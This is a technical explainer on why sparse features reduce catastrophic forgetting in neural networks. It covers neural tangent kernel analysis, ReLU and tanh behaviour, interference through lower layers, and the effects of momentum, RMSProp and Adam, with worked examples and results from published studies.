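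When every feature is 0 or 1, French's measure of overlap is this dot product divided by the number of units. French's workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, also reports that forgetting is worst when high overlap coincides with large errors on the new data, as the two-task formula implies.

Dense vectors can also have a dot product of zero, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do. At the same workshop, Stephan Lewandowsky reported that changing a network's inputs from 0s and 1s to −1s and 1s also reduced interference significantly. But ReLU features are never negative, so two vectors of them have a dot product of zero only if no feature is active in both.

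### How much do sparse features overlap?

Suppose two inputs each activate k of m units at random. Each of the first input's k units then has a k/m chance of being active for the second, so the two inputs share k²/m units on average. The chance that they share none is roughly e^(−k²/m). If features are 0 or 1, K(x_t, x_t) equals k, so a step on the new input changes the output for a random old input by, on average, k/m times as much as it changes the output for the new one.

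| Units (m) | Active (k) | Average number shared | Pairs sharing none | Average leak (k/m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2.5 | 7% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 82% | 1% |
| 9,000 | 40 | 0.18 | 84% | 0.4% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 98% | 0.1% |

Albus calculated the chances in the second and fourth rows and advised having at least 100 times as many cells as are active at once. In the first row, 5% of the layer's units are active, which would usually count as sparse, yet 93% of pairs share at least one active unit.

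A leak of 5% may seem harmless, but leaks in the same direction add up. Suppose that N new inputs all need their outputs to rise by 1, and that every pair of inputs, old or new, shares the average number of units. With c = k/m, the two-task formula (with no penalty) says that training on the new inputs raises the old output by

Nc / (1 + (N − 1)c)

In the first row of the table, the old output moves 0.05 times as far as the new ones after one new input, 0.51 times as far after 20, and 0.84 times as far after 100. In the last row, the ratio is only 0.09 after 100 new inputs, but it reaches 0.50 after 1,000. In general, the ratio is about half once the number of new inputs, N, reaches m/k, so a sparser code delays the damage but doesn't prevent it.

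When a network learns new classes, every new example pushes the old classes' scores down, so the leaks in this model don't cancel. They would cancel if half of the new outputs had to rise and half had to fall by the same amount.

The assumption that features overlap at random is also optimistic. Features are useful because they respond to similar inputs in similar ways, so photographs of two similar birds may share 25 of their 50 active units, instead of the 2.5 expected by chance. The leak between them is then one half. If the birds belong to different classes, their features overlap heavily even though the network needs to give different answers.

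### A test with fixed sparse features

In *Locality Sensitive Sparse Encoding for Learning World Models Online*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2024) tested how sparse fixed features must be before gradient descent stops forgetting. Their encoding resembles tile coding. It turns the input into several random pairs of coordinates, places each pair on its own grid, and activates the four grid points around it, with strengths that depend on the pair's exact position. With ten grids, at most 40 features are active. Making the grids finer adds features without raising this limit, so the researchers could vary sparsity without changing the maximum number of active features.

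The model had to predict sin(2πx²) for each number x in a stream whose average drifted over time. After training, the researchers measured its error over the whole range of x. Greater sparsity reduced the error, but with gradient descent the model kept forgetting until each grid had 30 divisions per side. At that size, it used 10 × 30 × 30 = 9,000 features, with 40 active, to represent a function of one number. Each gradient step used a batch of 50 examples, which lowered the error, so training on one example at a time might have needed even more sparsity.

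Liu and colleagues avoid forgetting by replacing gradient descent. With a linear output layer and squared loss, there is an exact formula for the weights that best fit all the data so far. The learner keeps two running sums over past examples,

A = sum of h(x)h(x)ᵀ,  B = sum of h(x)y

and sets the output weights to A⁻¹B. For this purpose the two sums contain everything that matters about the old examples, so the learner doesn't need to store the examples themselves.

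Inverting a matrix with 9,000 rows after every example would be slow, and here sparsity is useful for a different reason. A new example changes only the entries of A and B that belong to its active features. The method solves for the weights of those features and holds the rest fixed:

w_s = A_ss⁻¹ (B_s − A_sr w_r)

Here s stands for the active features and r for the rest, so the matrix to invert has at most 40 rows.

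In the earlier example, where the old and new inputs shared the second of three features, a gradient step corrected the new answer but made the old one wrong. Solving for the second and third weights instead gives weights of (0.5, 0.5, 1), which make both answers right. The old input's contribution to A and B keeps the second weight unchanged, so the whole correction goes to the third.

Each step solves for the active weights and holds the inactive ones fixed, so one step may not reach the best weights overall, but repeated steps move towards them. Liu and colleagues credit this solving, not the sparsity, with preventing forgetting. They used the method to predict what would happen next in six simulated control tasks. Agents that planned with these predictions did as well as or better than agents using neural networks retrained on all past data.

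The method needs fixed features. If the features changed, A and B would still describe the old ones, and the learner would need the old inputs to recompute A and B. A also has m² entries, or 81 million for 9,000 features.

### Winner-take-all units and dropout

Researchers have also looked for the benefit in networks whose hidden layers keep learning. In *Compete to Compute* (2013), Srivastava, Masci and colleagues grouped hidden units in pairs and let only the unit with the larger activation in each pair pass on its value. The other unit outputs zero and receives no training signal for that input. This design, called local winner-take-all, keeps half the units active, so it is only mildly sparse.

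They trained networks on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, with ten random starts for each type of unit. The error on the first five digits was:

| Hidden units | After learning 0–4 | After learning 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Local winner-take-all | 1.55% | 6.12% |
| ReLU | 1.30% | 16.63% |
| Sigmoid (smooth, between 0 and 1) | 1.38% | 57.84% |

Before training on the second set of digits, the researchers saved the output layer and started a new one. They restored the saved layer for the final test, so the table shows only the damage from changes in the hidden layers. A shared output layer would add further loss.

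The researchers also counted the units that different digits shared. Training reduced this overlap, but similar-looking digits such as 3 and 8 still shared more units than 1 and 2 did.

Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, pointed out that this experiment had used one pair of tasks and one group of training settings. They compared four activation functions, each with and without dropout, which switches off a random selection of units for each training example. For each of the eight combinations they tried 25 random settings on three pairs of tasks:

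- recognising digits, then the same digits with their pixels shuffled;
- judging whether reviews of one type of product were positive, then reviews of another type;
- one task with reviews and one with digits.

Dropout helped on all three task pairs, but the ranking of the activation functions changed from pair to pair. Winner-take-all units with standard training were the worst of the eight combinations on the two review tasks. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the idea that these units generally resist forgetting.

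It was unclear why dropout reduced forgetting. Spare capacity might explain it, since dropout often worked best with larger networks, but on the dissimilar tasks it usually worked best with smaller ones and still reduced forgetting. Sparsity isn't an obvious explanation either, because dropout turns off random units during training but uses all of them at test time.

Later tests on other tasks were less favourable. Pfülb, Gepperth and colleagues (2019), in *Catastrophic forgetting*, trained networks on five digits and then on the other five, with one output layer for all ten. A network that forgot the first five completely would score about 50%. Across eight ways of dividing the digits, fully connected networks averaged 63% without dropout, 61% with it and 68% with winner-take-all units. These were their best results when they chose the settings using data from both tasks. When they used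 only the data available at each stage, all three types of network forgot severely.

Pfülb and colleagues also repeated the shuffled-pixel test, and every method scored at least 95%, so the test does little to show which method would cope with new classes. *Less-forgetful Learning for Domain Expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) compares activation functions and reports that winner-take-all units performed about the same as ReLU.

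### Training a network to be sparse

Winner-take-all units fix the number of active units in advance. A network can instead be trained with a penalty that makes it learn sparse features. Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, used such a penalty for agents that learn to estimate future reward. These agents use their own estimates for later situations as training targets for earlier ones, so interference with one estimate can spread errors to others.

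Their method, SR-NN, calculates each hidden unit's average activation a over a batch of inputs and compares it with a limit b. The penalty for that unit is

ln(a/b) + b/a − 1 if a is above b, and 0 otherwise

With a target of b = 0.1, a unit whose activity averages 0.2 incurs a penalty of about 0.19, and one that averages 0.1 or less incurs none. The formula comes from comparing the unit's activity with a distribution densest at zero. An earlier version also penalised units for being less active than the target, and in several tasks it produced denser features than a network with no penalty.

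The researchers trained the hidden layers on a large batch of data collected in advance, froze them, and then let the agent learn only the output weights as it acted. In four simple control tasks, SR-NN learned about as well as tile coding. An ordinary network did poorly in all four and learned nothing in one of them, Catcher.

In another task, Puddle World, they chose five situations spread across the environment and counted how many of the 256 units in the last hidden layer each pair had in common:

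| Network | Average number of shared active units |
|---|---|
| SR-NN | 8.8 |
| Dropout | 31.2 |
| No penalty | 54.0 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 111.5 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 142.5 |

Only the first two, which also have the least overlap, gave stable estimates of future reward in Puddle World. Dropout failed in the other three tasks, where its features were less sparse. This supports French's account quite well, but the features were frozen. Once the agent starts learning, SR-NN is a linear layer on a fixed sparse code, like tile coding.

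### What sparsity costs

When two inputs activate disjoint sets of features, learning about one does not interfere with the other, but it also does not generalise to it, even if both have the same answer. French therefore expected sharpening to reduce generalisation somewhat. Lewandowsky's simulations suggested that the effect depends on the method. Sharpening reduced interference without hurting generalisation, but designs with fixed hidden units that respond to separate regions of the input did hurt it.

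Sparsity also reduces capacity. A linear layer on 1,000 features can fit up to 1,000 arbitrary answers if the feature vectors are linearly independent, but if each input activates 50 units, only 20 inputs can have sets of active units that don't overlap. French found that sharpening stopped working on large data sets because it left too few possible hidden patterns. He then tried patterns that were well separated but involved more units, and reported significantly less forgetting.

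Fixed sparse features work less well as inputs grow. Liu, Du and colleagues compared several encodings, each with a similar number of active features, on removing noise from small patches of handwritten digits. On patches of 9 pixels, a linear layer on their sparse encoding had about 22% less error than a neural network. On patches of 49 pixels, it had about 21% more error than the network, and an encoding based on tile coding had more than twice the network's error.

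Features can also be too sparse for the task. When Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues penalised the size of the activations directly, only 2–3% of units were active per input in Catcher and the agents performed poorly, although a similar level of sparsity had worked in Puddle World. They also tried keeping only the k most active units for each input, but this often discarded important activations and left some units permanently inactive.

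## Why are sparse features not enough once the features are learned?

With fixed features, training on one input cannot change the network's output on another input that shares none of its active features. But most networks also train the weights that produce the features, so this guarantee no longer holds. *Elephant Neural Networks* (Lan and Mahmood, 2023) shows why by working out the neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a network whose hidden layer learns. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) repeats the argument and adds an example with tanh.

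The papers first describe what the kernel K should look like. K(x_t, x_t) must not be zero, because otherwise a step on x_t could not correct the network's error there. K(x, x_t) should be close to zero whenever x is dissimilar to x_t, so that the correction stays local. The papers don't require K to be zero at every other input, because the network would then generalise no better than a lookup table. They don't define "dissimilar", but suggest the distance between the inputs as one possible measure.

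Lan and Mahmood conclude that fixed sparse features usually meet both conditions. Liu and colleagues apply the same analysis to their own encoding and are more doubtful, even about fixed features, because sparse features still often overlap. When the hidden layer learns, however, K can be large even for two inputs that share no features.

### Where the second sum comes from

Take a network with m hidden units and one output. Unit i has incoming weights v_i, a constant offset or bias b_i, and an output weight u_i. For an input x,

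z_i = v_i · x + b_i,  f(x) = u₁φ(z₁) + u₂φ(z₂) + … + u_mφ(z_m)

Write h_i(x) for the unit's feature φ(z_i), and s_i(x) for its activation slope φ′(z_i). The chain rule gives the derivative of the output with respect to each of the unit's weights:

- for the output weight u_i, it is h_i(x);
- for the incoming weights v_i, it is u_i s_i(x) x;
- for the bias b_i, it is u_i s_i(x).

The output weight multiplies the feature, so it has no effect on the output when the feature is zero. A change in an incoming weight changes z_i in proportion to the input. The slope determines how much this changes the feature, and the output weight determines how much the change in the feature affects the output.

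K is the dot product of these derivatives at two inputs. Multiplying them and adding up over the units gives

K(x, x_t) = Σ h_i(x)h_i(x_t) + (x · x_t + 1) Σ u_i² s_i(x)s_i(x_t)

The first sum is the kernel of a network with fixed features. The second appears because the hidden layer learns. In it, x · x_t comes from the incoming weights and the 1 comes from the biases. The second sum contains the slopes of the features but not the features, so making the features sparse shrinks the first sum but does not necessarily shrink the second.

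When the features are learned, a gradient step can change nearly all of a network's weights even if the features are sparse. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, none of them zero, and 1,000 tanh units, of which 50 are active. A gradient step changes only 50 of the 1,000 output weights. But a tanh unit has a non-zero slope whether or not it is active, so the step also changes all 785,000 incoming weights and biases. In total, it changes 99.9% of the network's weights.

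Mirzadeh and colleagues proved that one step on a new task raises the old task's loss by at most an amount proportional to the number of non-zero entries in the new task's gradient. This bound can be very loose, since it doesn't account for whether the new gradient points in a direction that affects the old task's loss. Sparse features barely lower the bound in the tanh network above, because they set only 950 of the gradient's 786,000 entries to zero.

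### A slip in the published formula

Both papers take one more step and move the output weights outside the second sum:

(u₁² + … + u_m²)(x · x_t + 1)[s₁(x)s₁(x_t) + … + s_m(x)s_m(x_t)]

Factoring the sum this way is not valid in general, because each unit's slopes should be multiplied by that unit's own output weight. For example, suppose two units have output weights 1 and 0, and only the second has a non-zero slope for both inputs. Since the second unit's output weight is 0, changing its incoming weights does not affect the output. The correct sum is therefore zero, but the factored version is positive whenever x · x_t is above −1.

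The next-to-last line of the proof is correct in both papers. *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey by Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), also keeps the squared output weight inside the sum.

Lan and Mahmood's conclusion still holds, because it requires only that the second sum can be non-zero when the first is zero. But the slip overstates the second sum. If all m units have output weights of the same size, the factored version is m times too large.

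### An example with two tanh units

Lan and colleagues point out that if a tanh unit has z = 0 for one input and a positive z for another, the product of its features for the two inputs is zero, but the product of its slopes is not. In a network with two such units, two inputs can activate entirely different units and still interfere with each other.

Let the input be a single number. Both units have an incoming weight of 1 and an output weight of 1, and their biases are 0 and −1. For the inputs 0 and 1, the two units then have these values:

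| | Input 0 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0 and −1 | 1 and 0 |
| Features | 0 and −0.76 | 0.76 and 0 |
| Slopes | 1 and 0.42 | 0.42 and 1 |

Only the second unit is active for input 0, and only the first for input 1. The first sum is therefore zero. The second is not:

K(0, 1) = 0 + (0 × 1 + 1)(1 × 0.42 + 0.42 × 1) ≈ 0.84

K(1, 1) ≈ 0.58 + (1 × 1 + 1)(0.176 + 1) ≈ 2.93

Dividing the first by the second shows that 29% of a small correction at input 1 leaks to input 0. K(0, 0) is only about 1.76, so 48% of a small correction at input 0 leaks to input 1.

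These are first-order estimates, but an actual step gives similar results. A step sized to raise the output at 1 by 0.1 also raises the output at 0 from −0.762 to −0.732. If the hidden layer were frozen, the output at 0 would not change.

The example works because a tanh unit outputs zero only at z = 0, where its slope is steepest. Training can therefore move an inactive tanh unit's incoming weights especially far. Pushing tanh features towards zero reduces the first sum but maximizes the slopes in the second.

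One such example proves that sparse features do not guarantee protection once the hidden layer learns, even when two inputs have disjoint active sets. The proof covers a single training step, to first order. It does not show how often sparse features fail in practice or how much they still help, and a non-zero K does not always make the old answer worse. Lan and Mahmood write that sparse features alone are "not effective enough". On a simple regression task, their network trained to have sparse features had an error of 0.41, compared with 0.45–0.47 for ordinary networks. They designed the elephant activation function to make both sums small.

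### How large is the leak?

The output weights largely determine the size of the second sum. Suppose that a network has 1,000 tanh units and that each of two inputs activates 50 of them, with none in common. Let z be 1 for the active units and 0 for the rest, and let the two inputs be perpendicular vectors of length 1. By most measures these inputs are dissimilar. If every output weight has size u, the kernel is

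K(old, new) ≈ 942u²,  K(new, new) ≈ 29 + 1,918u²

Most of the 942 comes from the 900 units that are inactive for both inputs. The leak is then:

| Size of each output weight | K(old, new) | K(new, new) | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.032 | 0.94 | 30.9 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 48.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 942 | 1,947 | 48% |

The first row is close to how a network usually begins training. Golikov and colleagues explain that a standard way of choosing the initial weights makes the output weights smaller in wider networks, so that their squares add up to about 1. The first sum then grows in proportion to the width, while the second stays about the same size. A wide network may therefore leak very little through its hidden layer at the start of training. The factored formula would give a leak of 48% in this row too, so the slip matters a good deal in judging how serious the problem is.

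The output weights start small in this set-up, but their gradients do not shrink with width, so training can quickly increase them unless the learning rate is small enough. Under the scaling that theorists use to reach the linearised regime, both sums keep a fixed size as the width grows, so extra width does not remove the second sum.

The leak also depends on the factor x · x_t + 1. In the earlier example with two tanh units, adding 1 to both inputs and subtracting 1 from both biases leaves every z, feature and slope unchanged. But the inputs are now 1 and 2, and the leak from the larger input to the smaller rises from 29% to 39%. In this sense, sparse features offer less protection when the inputs are far from zero.

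This may partly explain Lewandowsky's finding that changing inputs from 0s and 1s to −1s and 1s reduced interference. For random patterns of 100 inputs, each equally likely to take either value, the factor with 0s and 1s averages 26 for two different patterns and 51 for a pattern paired with itself. With −1s and 1s, the averages are 1 and 101. The average for different patterns therefore falls from about half of the average for a pattern paired with itself to about 1% of it, whatever the hidden units do. Images usually enter a network as brightness values. If these are never negative and the activation function never decreases, no term in the second sum can be negative, so leaks through different units cannot cancel.

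A shared output layer adds another kind of interference. With fixed features, a step on one class's score changes only that class's score on other inputs. When the features learn, the step also changes the scores of other classes that use the same hidden units. For class c on the old input and class d on the new one, the kernel is

(x · x_t + 1) Σ u_ci u_di s_i(x)s_i(x_t)

where u_ci is the weight from unit i to class c. Suppose that the two tanh units also feed a rival class with output weights of −1 and −1. Raising the first class's score at input 1 by 0.1 then lowers the rival's score at input 0 by about 0.03, although the two inputs share no active unit.

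A derivation in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) shows that these terms vanish in an infinitely wide network with random weights. They generally remain at finite width, and training gives the classes related output weights. For example, a classifier that uses one feature to distinguish two kinds of bird may well give that feature a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other.

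### The ReLU exception

The tanh examples depend on inactive units having a non-zero slope, whereas an inactive ReLU unit has a slope of zero. If two inputs have disjoint active sets in a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, every term in both sums contains a zero factor, so K is zero even though the hidden layer is learning. This exception follows from the chain rule and is not a finding of Lan and Mahmood's.

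*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) describes each ReLU unit as a gate that is open or closed. A closed gate blocks both the unit's output and its training signal. In the earlier network with 784 inputs and 1,000 units, a training step with 50 active ReLU units changes 39,300 weights, or 5% of the total, instead of 99.9%.

Whether sparse features also give sparse gradients therefore depends on the activation function:

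| Activation function | Where the output is close to zero | Slope there |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z below or just above 0 | 0 below, 1 above |
| Sigmoid | z far below 0 | Close to 0 |
| Tanh | z near 0 | Close to 1 |
| ELU (z if positive, otherwise e^z − 1) | z near 0 | Close to 1 |

If French used the usual sigmoid units, a unit with activation a has a slope of a(1 − a), which is about 0.01 when a is 0.01. In that case, French was right to expect training to leave the weights around a nearly inactive unit almost unchanged, but the same reasoning fails for tanh units.

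The ReLU exception holds only while the active sets remain disjoint. A step on x_t changes the incoming weights of the units that are active for x_t, and this also changes their z for the old input x, by

−η L′ u_i (x · x_t + 1)

As long as each of these z values stays negative, the old output does not change, however large the step. But if one becomes positive, its unit switches on for the old input. This cannot happen with fixed sparse features. Lakshminarayanan and Singh found that the gates of ReLU networks keep changing during training and that these changes improve generalisation, so freezing the gates to preserve the exception would lose that improvement.

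### Small outputs and output biases

Even before any unit switches on or off, the exception holds only if the two inputs share no active units at all. A ReLU unit with an output of 0.01 has the same slope as one with an output of 10. Suppose x · x_t = 1 and a unit has an output weight of 1 and an output of 0.01 for both inputs. It adds 0.0001 to the first sum and 2 to the second. This unit would add very little to French's measure of overlap, although it could be the main source of interference.

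A training penalty can cause this problem if it makes activations small without making them zero. The penalty reduces the first sum but leaves the slopes in the second sum at 1. When measuring sparsity in a ReLU network that is still learning, one should therefore count the units with positive z, not those whose output exceeds some positive threshold.

A trainable bias on the output layer also causes interference. It acts as a feature that is always on, so it adds 1 to K for every pair of inputs, regardless of which features are active. The same kind of term appears in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, where the kernel of a single linear layer is a scaled product of the two inputs plus a constant from the bias.

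These small leaks add up as well, because every new example pushes on the same bias. Suppose that the hidden layer is frozen, that each input has 50 features equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, and that no two inputs share a feature. If N new outputs must each rise by 1, the two-task formula (with no penalty) gives a rise in the old output of

N / (N + 50)

The old output moves only 2% as far as the new one after one new input, but half as far after 50 and two thirds as far after 100. Without the bias, the old output would not move at all. In class-incremental learning, each class has its own output bias, and training only on new classes tends to lower the biases of the old ones. Removing or freezing the output biases eliminates their contribution to the kernel.

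### Interference through lower layers

Adding another hidden layer breaks the ReLU exception even if the output layer has no bias. In a network with several layers, K has one term for each layer of weights. Golikov and colleagues derive it from the chain rule. Leaving out biases and their scaling factors, each term is a product of two overlaps:

(overlap of the features entering the weights) × (overlap of the training signals at the units they lead to)

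The training signal at a unit is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that unit's z. A term is zero if either the features or the training signals have zero overlap. But two inputs that activate no common units in the top hidden layer can still have overlapping features and training signals in lower layers.

The following example is calculated directly from the chain rule and, again, is not a result from Lan and Mahmood's papers. It uses a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, one output, and no biases. The first weight matrix is the identity, so the first hidden layer passes positive inputs on unchanged. The incoming weights of the two units in the second hidden layer are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both output weights are 1.

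For the input A = (2, 1), the first hidden layer's features are (2, 1) and the second's are (1, 0). For B = (1, 2), they are (1, 2) and (0, 1). Each input activates only one unit in the top hidden layer, and the two inputs activate different units. The output is 1 for both inputs.

The output weights cause no interference, because the top features do not overlap. The second layer of weights causes none either, since each input sends a training signal only to its own top unit. But both training signals then continue down to the first hidden layer. For A the signal there is (1, −1), and for B it is (−1, 1), which gives an overlap of −2. The inputs themselves have a dot product of 4, so the first layer of weights contributes −8:

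| Weights | K(A, B) | K(A, A) |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0 × 1 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Second layer | 4 × 0 = 0 | 5 × 1 = 5 |
| First layer | 4 × (−2) = −8 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Total | −8 | 16 |

To first order, raising the output on A by 1 therefore lowers the output on B by 0.5. An actual step sized to raise A's output by 0.1 changes the first hidden layer's features for B from (1, 2) to (1.025, 1.975). The top unit for B takes the difference between these features, which falls from 1 to 0.95 even though the unit's own weights have not changed.

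Disjoint active sets in one hidden layer thus protect only the weights that lead directly into or out of that layer. A network with two hidden layers needs disjoint active sets in both to guarantee that K is zero. With three hidden layers and no biases, disjoint active sets in the first and third are enough, because every layer of weights leads into or out of one of them. If the hidden units have trainable biases, the guarantee requires disjoint active sets in every hidden layer. This is a demanding condition, since deep networks are useful largely because different inputs can share lower-level features.

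Counting shared paths can underestimate this interference. A path runs from an input to the output through one unit in each hidden layer, and is active when all those units are on. *Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2024) measures the similarity of two inputs by the number of active paths they share. In a ReLU network, this number is the product of the number of units in each hidden layer that are on for both inputs. If the inputs have no active units in common in at least one layer, the product is zero, as in the example, where it is 2 × 0 = 0.

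This path count would be the right kernel if every path had its own value that training could adjust separately. But paths in an ordinary network share weights. For example, a path from the first input to A's top unit and a path from the same input to B's top unit can both start with the same first-layer weight. Training on A changes that weight, which also changes the output on B.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh proved that the path count does determine the NTK in one limit. They held the gates fixed, chose the other weights at random and independently of the gates, and let the width go to infinity. The kernel K then becomes proportional to the dot product of the inputs multiplied by the number of active paths they share, so disjoint active sets in a single layer reduce K to zero.

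The interference in the two-layer example must therefore come from its small width or its particular weights. The training signals that reach the lower layer for A and B pass through the incoming weights of different top units. If those weights are random, the two signals are nearly perpendicular in a wide layer. Their cosine similarity typically has a magnitude of about 0.1 with 100 lower-layer units and 0.03 with 1,000, and its sign varies from pair to pair. In the example, the two sets of weights are opposites, so the cosine is −1.

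A trained network can fall anywhere between these cases. Two top units that learn to distinguish similar inputs must respond to the differences between those inputs, and they can do this with opposite weights, as in the example. Even a wide network can then still have interference, because training has replaced the random weights that made the signals perpendicular.

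## What else undoes the protection that sparse features give?

The kernel describes one small step of plain gradient descent. Actual training takes thousands of steps, usually with an optimiser that also uses past gradients and an output layer in which raising one class's probability lowers the others'. Each of these differences can spoil old answers that a single step would have left unchanged.

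### Active sets move

Training on new data can gradually switch on a ReLU unit for an old input, even if the old and new inputs share no active units at first. Suppose a unit that is active on the new data has a pre-activation of z = −0.5 on an old input, and each training step raises this by 0.02. The old output doesn't change for the first 25 steps. The 26th step turns the unit on for the old input too, and every later step that changes the unit also changes the old output.

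Many sparse networks use a Top-K rule, which keeps the k most active units in a layer and sets the rest to zero. When one unit enters the top k, another drops out. For example, if k = 2 and three units have activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 on an old input, the first two stay active. If training on new data raises the third unit's activation on that input to 0.85, the second unit is set to zero and stops contributing to the old answer, even though its own weights haven't changed.

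Some versions of top-k selection also subtract the (k+1)th largest activation from the units that stay on. This makes the change smooth when one unit replaces another, but it also lets an inactive unit affect the old answer. With k = 2, for example, if the third-largest activation rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the two active features fall from 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.3 and 0.2.

When lower layers train as well, the inputs to every unit above them change. In *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023) got good results from a Top-K layer on top of a frozen image network. When they trained the two together, many hidden units stopped responding to any input and the network forgot its earlier tasks. They believe this was largely because the sparse layer's inputs kept changing.

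### Optimisers that move idle weights

Momentum replaces the current gradient g with a running sum of past ones:

m ← 0.9m + g,  w ← w − ηm

A weight can therefore keep moving when its gradient is zero. Take an output weight of 1 whose unit has a feature of 1 for some old input, and suppose that the correct weight is 0. With squared loss the gradient is 1. The old input comes up once, and after that the network trains only on new data that never activate the unit. With η = 0.2:

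| Step | Gradient | m | Weight with momentum | Weight without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

The extra movement helps until the weight passes 0 on the seventh step. The weight then continues to −1, where it is as wrong as it was at the start. If the old input had kept coming up, the overshoot would have produced gradients in the opposite direction, but an idle unit gets no such correction.

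RMSProp, another common optimiser, has a different problem. It divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients:

a ← 0.99a + 0.01g²,  w ← w − ηg/√a

RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. While the gradient is zero, the weight stays where it is, but the average decays towards zero. With a decay rate of 0.99, a gradient g that arrives after a long gap brings the average to only about 0.01g², so the weight moves by about ten times the learning rate, however small g is. Under a steady gradient, it would move by about the learning rate at each step. Adam divides a running average of gradients by a similar square root, so an isolated gradient also moves the weight too far, and the weight keeps moving after the gradient returns to zero. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.99, the total movement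 is about ten times the learning rate, spread over the steps that follow.

Weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including the weights of idle units. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple linear model in which two tasks use completely different features. Plain gradient descent on the second task leaves the first task's features unchanged, but weight decay makes them fade. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01%, an idle unit's weights fall to 37% of their original values after 10,000 steps. In a ReLU network without biases, the unit's contribution to the output falls to about 14%, because both its incoming and output weights have shrunk. The old classes keep their order relative to one another, but their scores shrink relative to those of the new classes.

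### The sparse distributed memory network

Bricken and colleagues came across the optimiser problem while building a network based on sparse distributed memory, a 1988 model of how the brain might store patterns. Each neuron in the model has an address. The model stores a pattern by adding it to the contents of all neurons with nearby addresses, and recalls it by summing the contents of the neurons whose addresses are near the query.

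Their version is a network with one hidden layer, whose incoming weights act as the addresses and output weights as the contents. It uses the Top-K rule with subtraction, has no biases or negative weights, and rescales inputs and incoming weights to length 1. Training starts with k equal to the size of the layer and gradually lowers it, so that every unit learns something before the competition begins.

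They tested it on Split CIFAR-10 with a shared output layer. A frozen network turned each photograph into 256 numbers, and the hidden layer had already trained on a much larger set of images. The network then made 2,000 passes through each pair of classes. With 1,000 hidden units, of which ten were active, it finished at 63%. A network trained on all ten classes together reached 93%. The researchers then changed one part of the design at a time:

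| Change | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain gradient descent) | 63% |
| Negative weights allowed | 57% |
| Momentum | 54% |
| Top-K without subtraction | 38% |
| No gradual reduction of k | 35% |
| Adam | 23% |
| RMSProp | 20% |
| Biases on the hidden units | 20% |
| No rescaling to length 1 | 20% |
| Biases on the output layer | 20% |

A network that had retained only the last pair of classes would score 20%, so several of these changes removed essentially all the protection, even though ten units were still active for each input. Top-K without the other parts of the design scored 29%.

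Bricken and colleagues call the optimiser problem "stale momentum". They consider the outsized steps after a quiet period more harmful than the drift of idle units, and their scores support this. RMSProp never moves an idle unit, yet it did worse than ordinary momentum, which does. When they trained on raw images, they also saw RMSProp and Adam permanently silence more and more units. Losing units matters more in a sparse network than in a dense one, because a sparse network needs spare units so that new classes don't have to take over those used by old classes. An ordinary ReLU network lost up to 95% of its units in the same way with only minor effects on its accuracy.

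The biases and the lack of rescaling weakened the protection by letting a few units grow larger weights or biases than the rest. These units won the competition on almost every input, so although each input still had ten active units, they were often the same ten.

Even the full design forgot a good deal. Adding a penalty on changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks raised its accuracy from 63% to 83%.

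### When adaptive optimisers help

Keskinen (2024), in *Hard ASH*, reports the opposite result for optimisers. Hard ASH is an activation function that lets a unit through only if its z is well above the average for the layer:

output = clip(z, 0, 2) × gate(α(z − μ − cσ))

Here clip limits z to between 0 and 2, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of z across the layer. The gate rises from 0 to 1, and a higher α makes it steeper. A higher c makes the features sparser. The best settings left roughly 1–3% of units active.

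The function is flat wherever its output is 0 or 2, so training changes the incoming weights only of units that are close to switching. Keskinen's intuition is that the same limit applies to outgoing weights, but a unit stuck at 2 still has a non-zero feature, so its outgoing weights keep changing.

Keskinen trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on Split MNIST with a shared output layer, making a single pass through the data:

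| Activation | Adagrad | RMSProp | Adam | Momentum | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ASH | 78.3% | 77.7% | 71.6% | 65.1% | 52.9% |
| Top-K with subtraction | 76.0% | 75.0% | 71.5% | 66.3% | 51.5% |
| ReLU | 43.8% | 39.7% | 49.2% | 35.7% | 19.8% |

In Keskinen's experiments, sparsity helped with every optimiser, but plain gradient descent, the best choice for Bricken and colleagues, was the worst. The settings explain much of this. Adagrad divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, which never decays, so a period of small gradients cannot lead to an outsized step. Keskinen's RMSProp had a decay rate of around 0.999 and the whole run took only about 940 steps, so its average had little time to decay either.

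Both optimisers also take large steps early in training and smaller ones later, which seems to be a large part of their advantage. Plain gradient descent with a falling learning rate reached 72.4%, and Adam rose to 76.7% when Keskinen removed a correction that holds back its first steps. Smaller steps protect old answers, as Zheng and colleagues' bound implies, but the best networks struggled to learn the last pair of digits. When all the digits were available together, a ReLU network reached 91.3% with these optimiser settings and 96.9% with ordinary ones.

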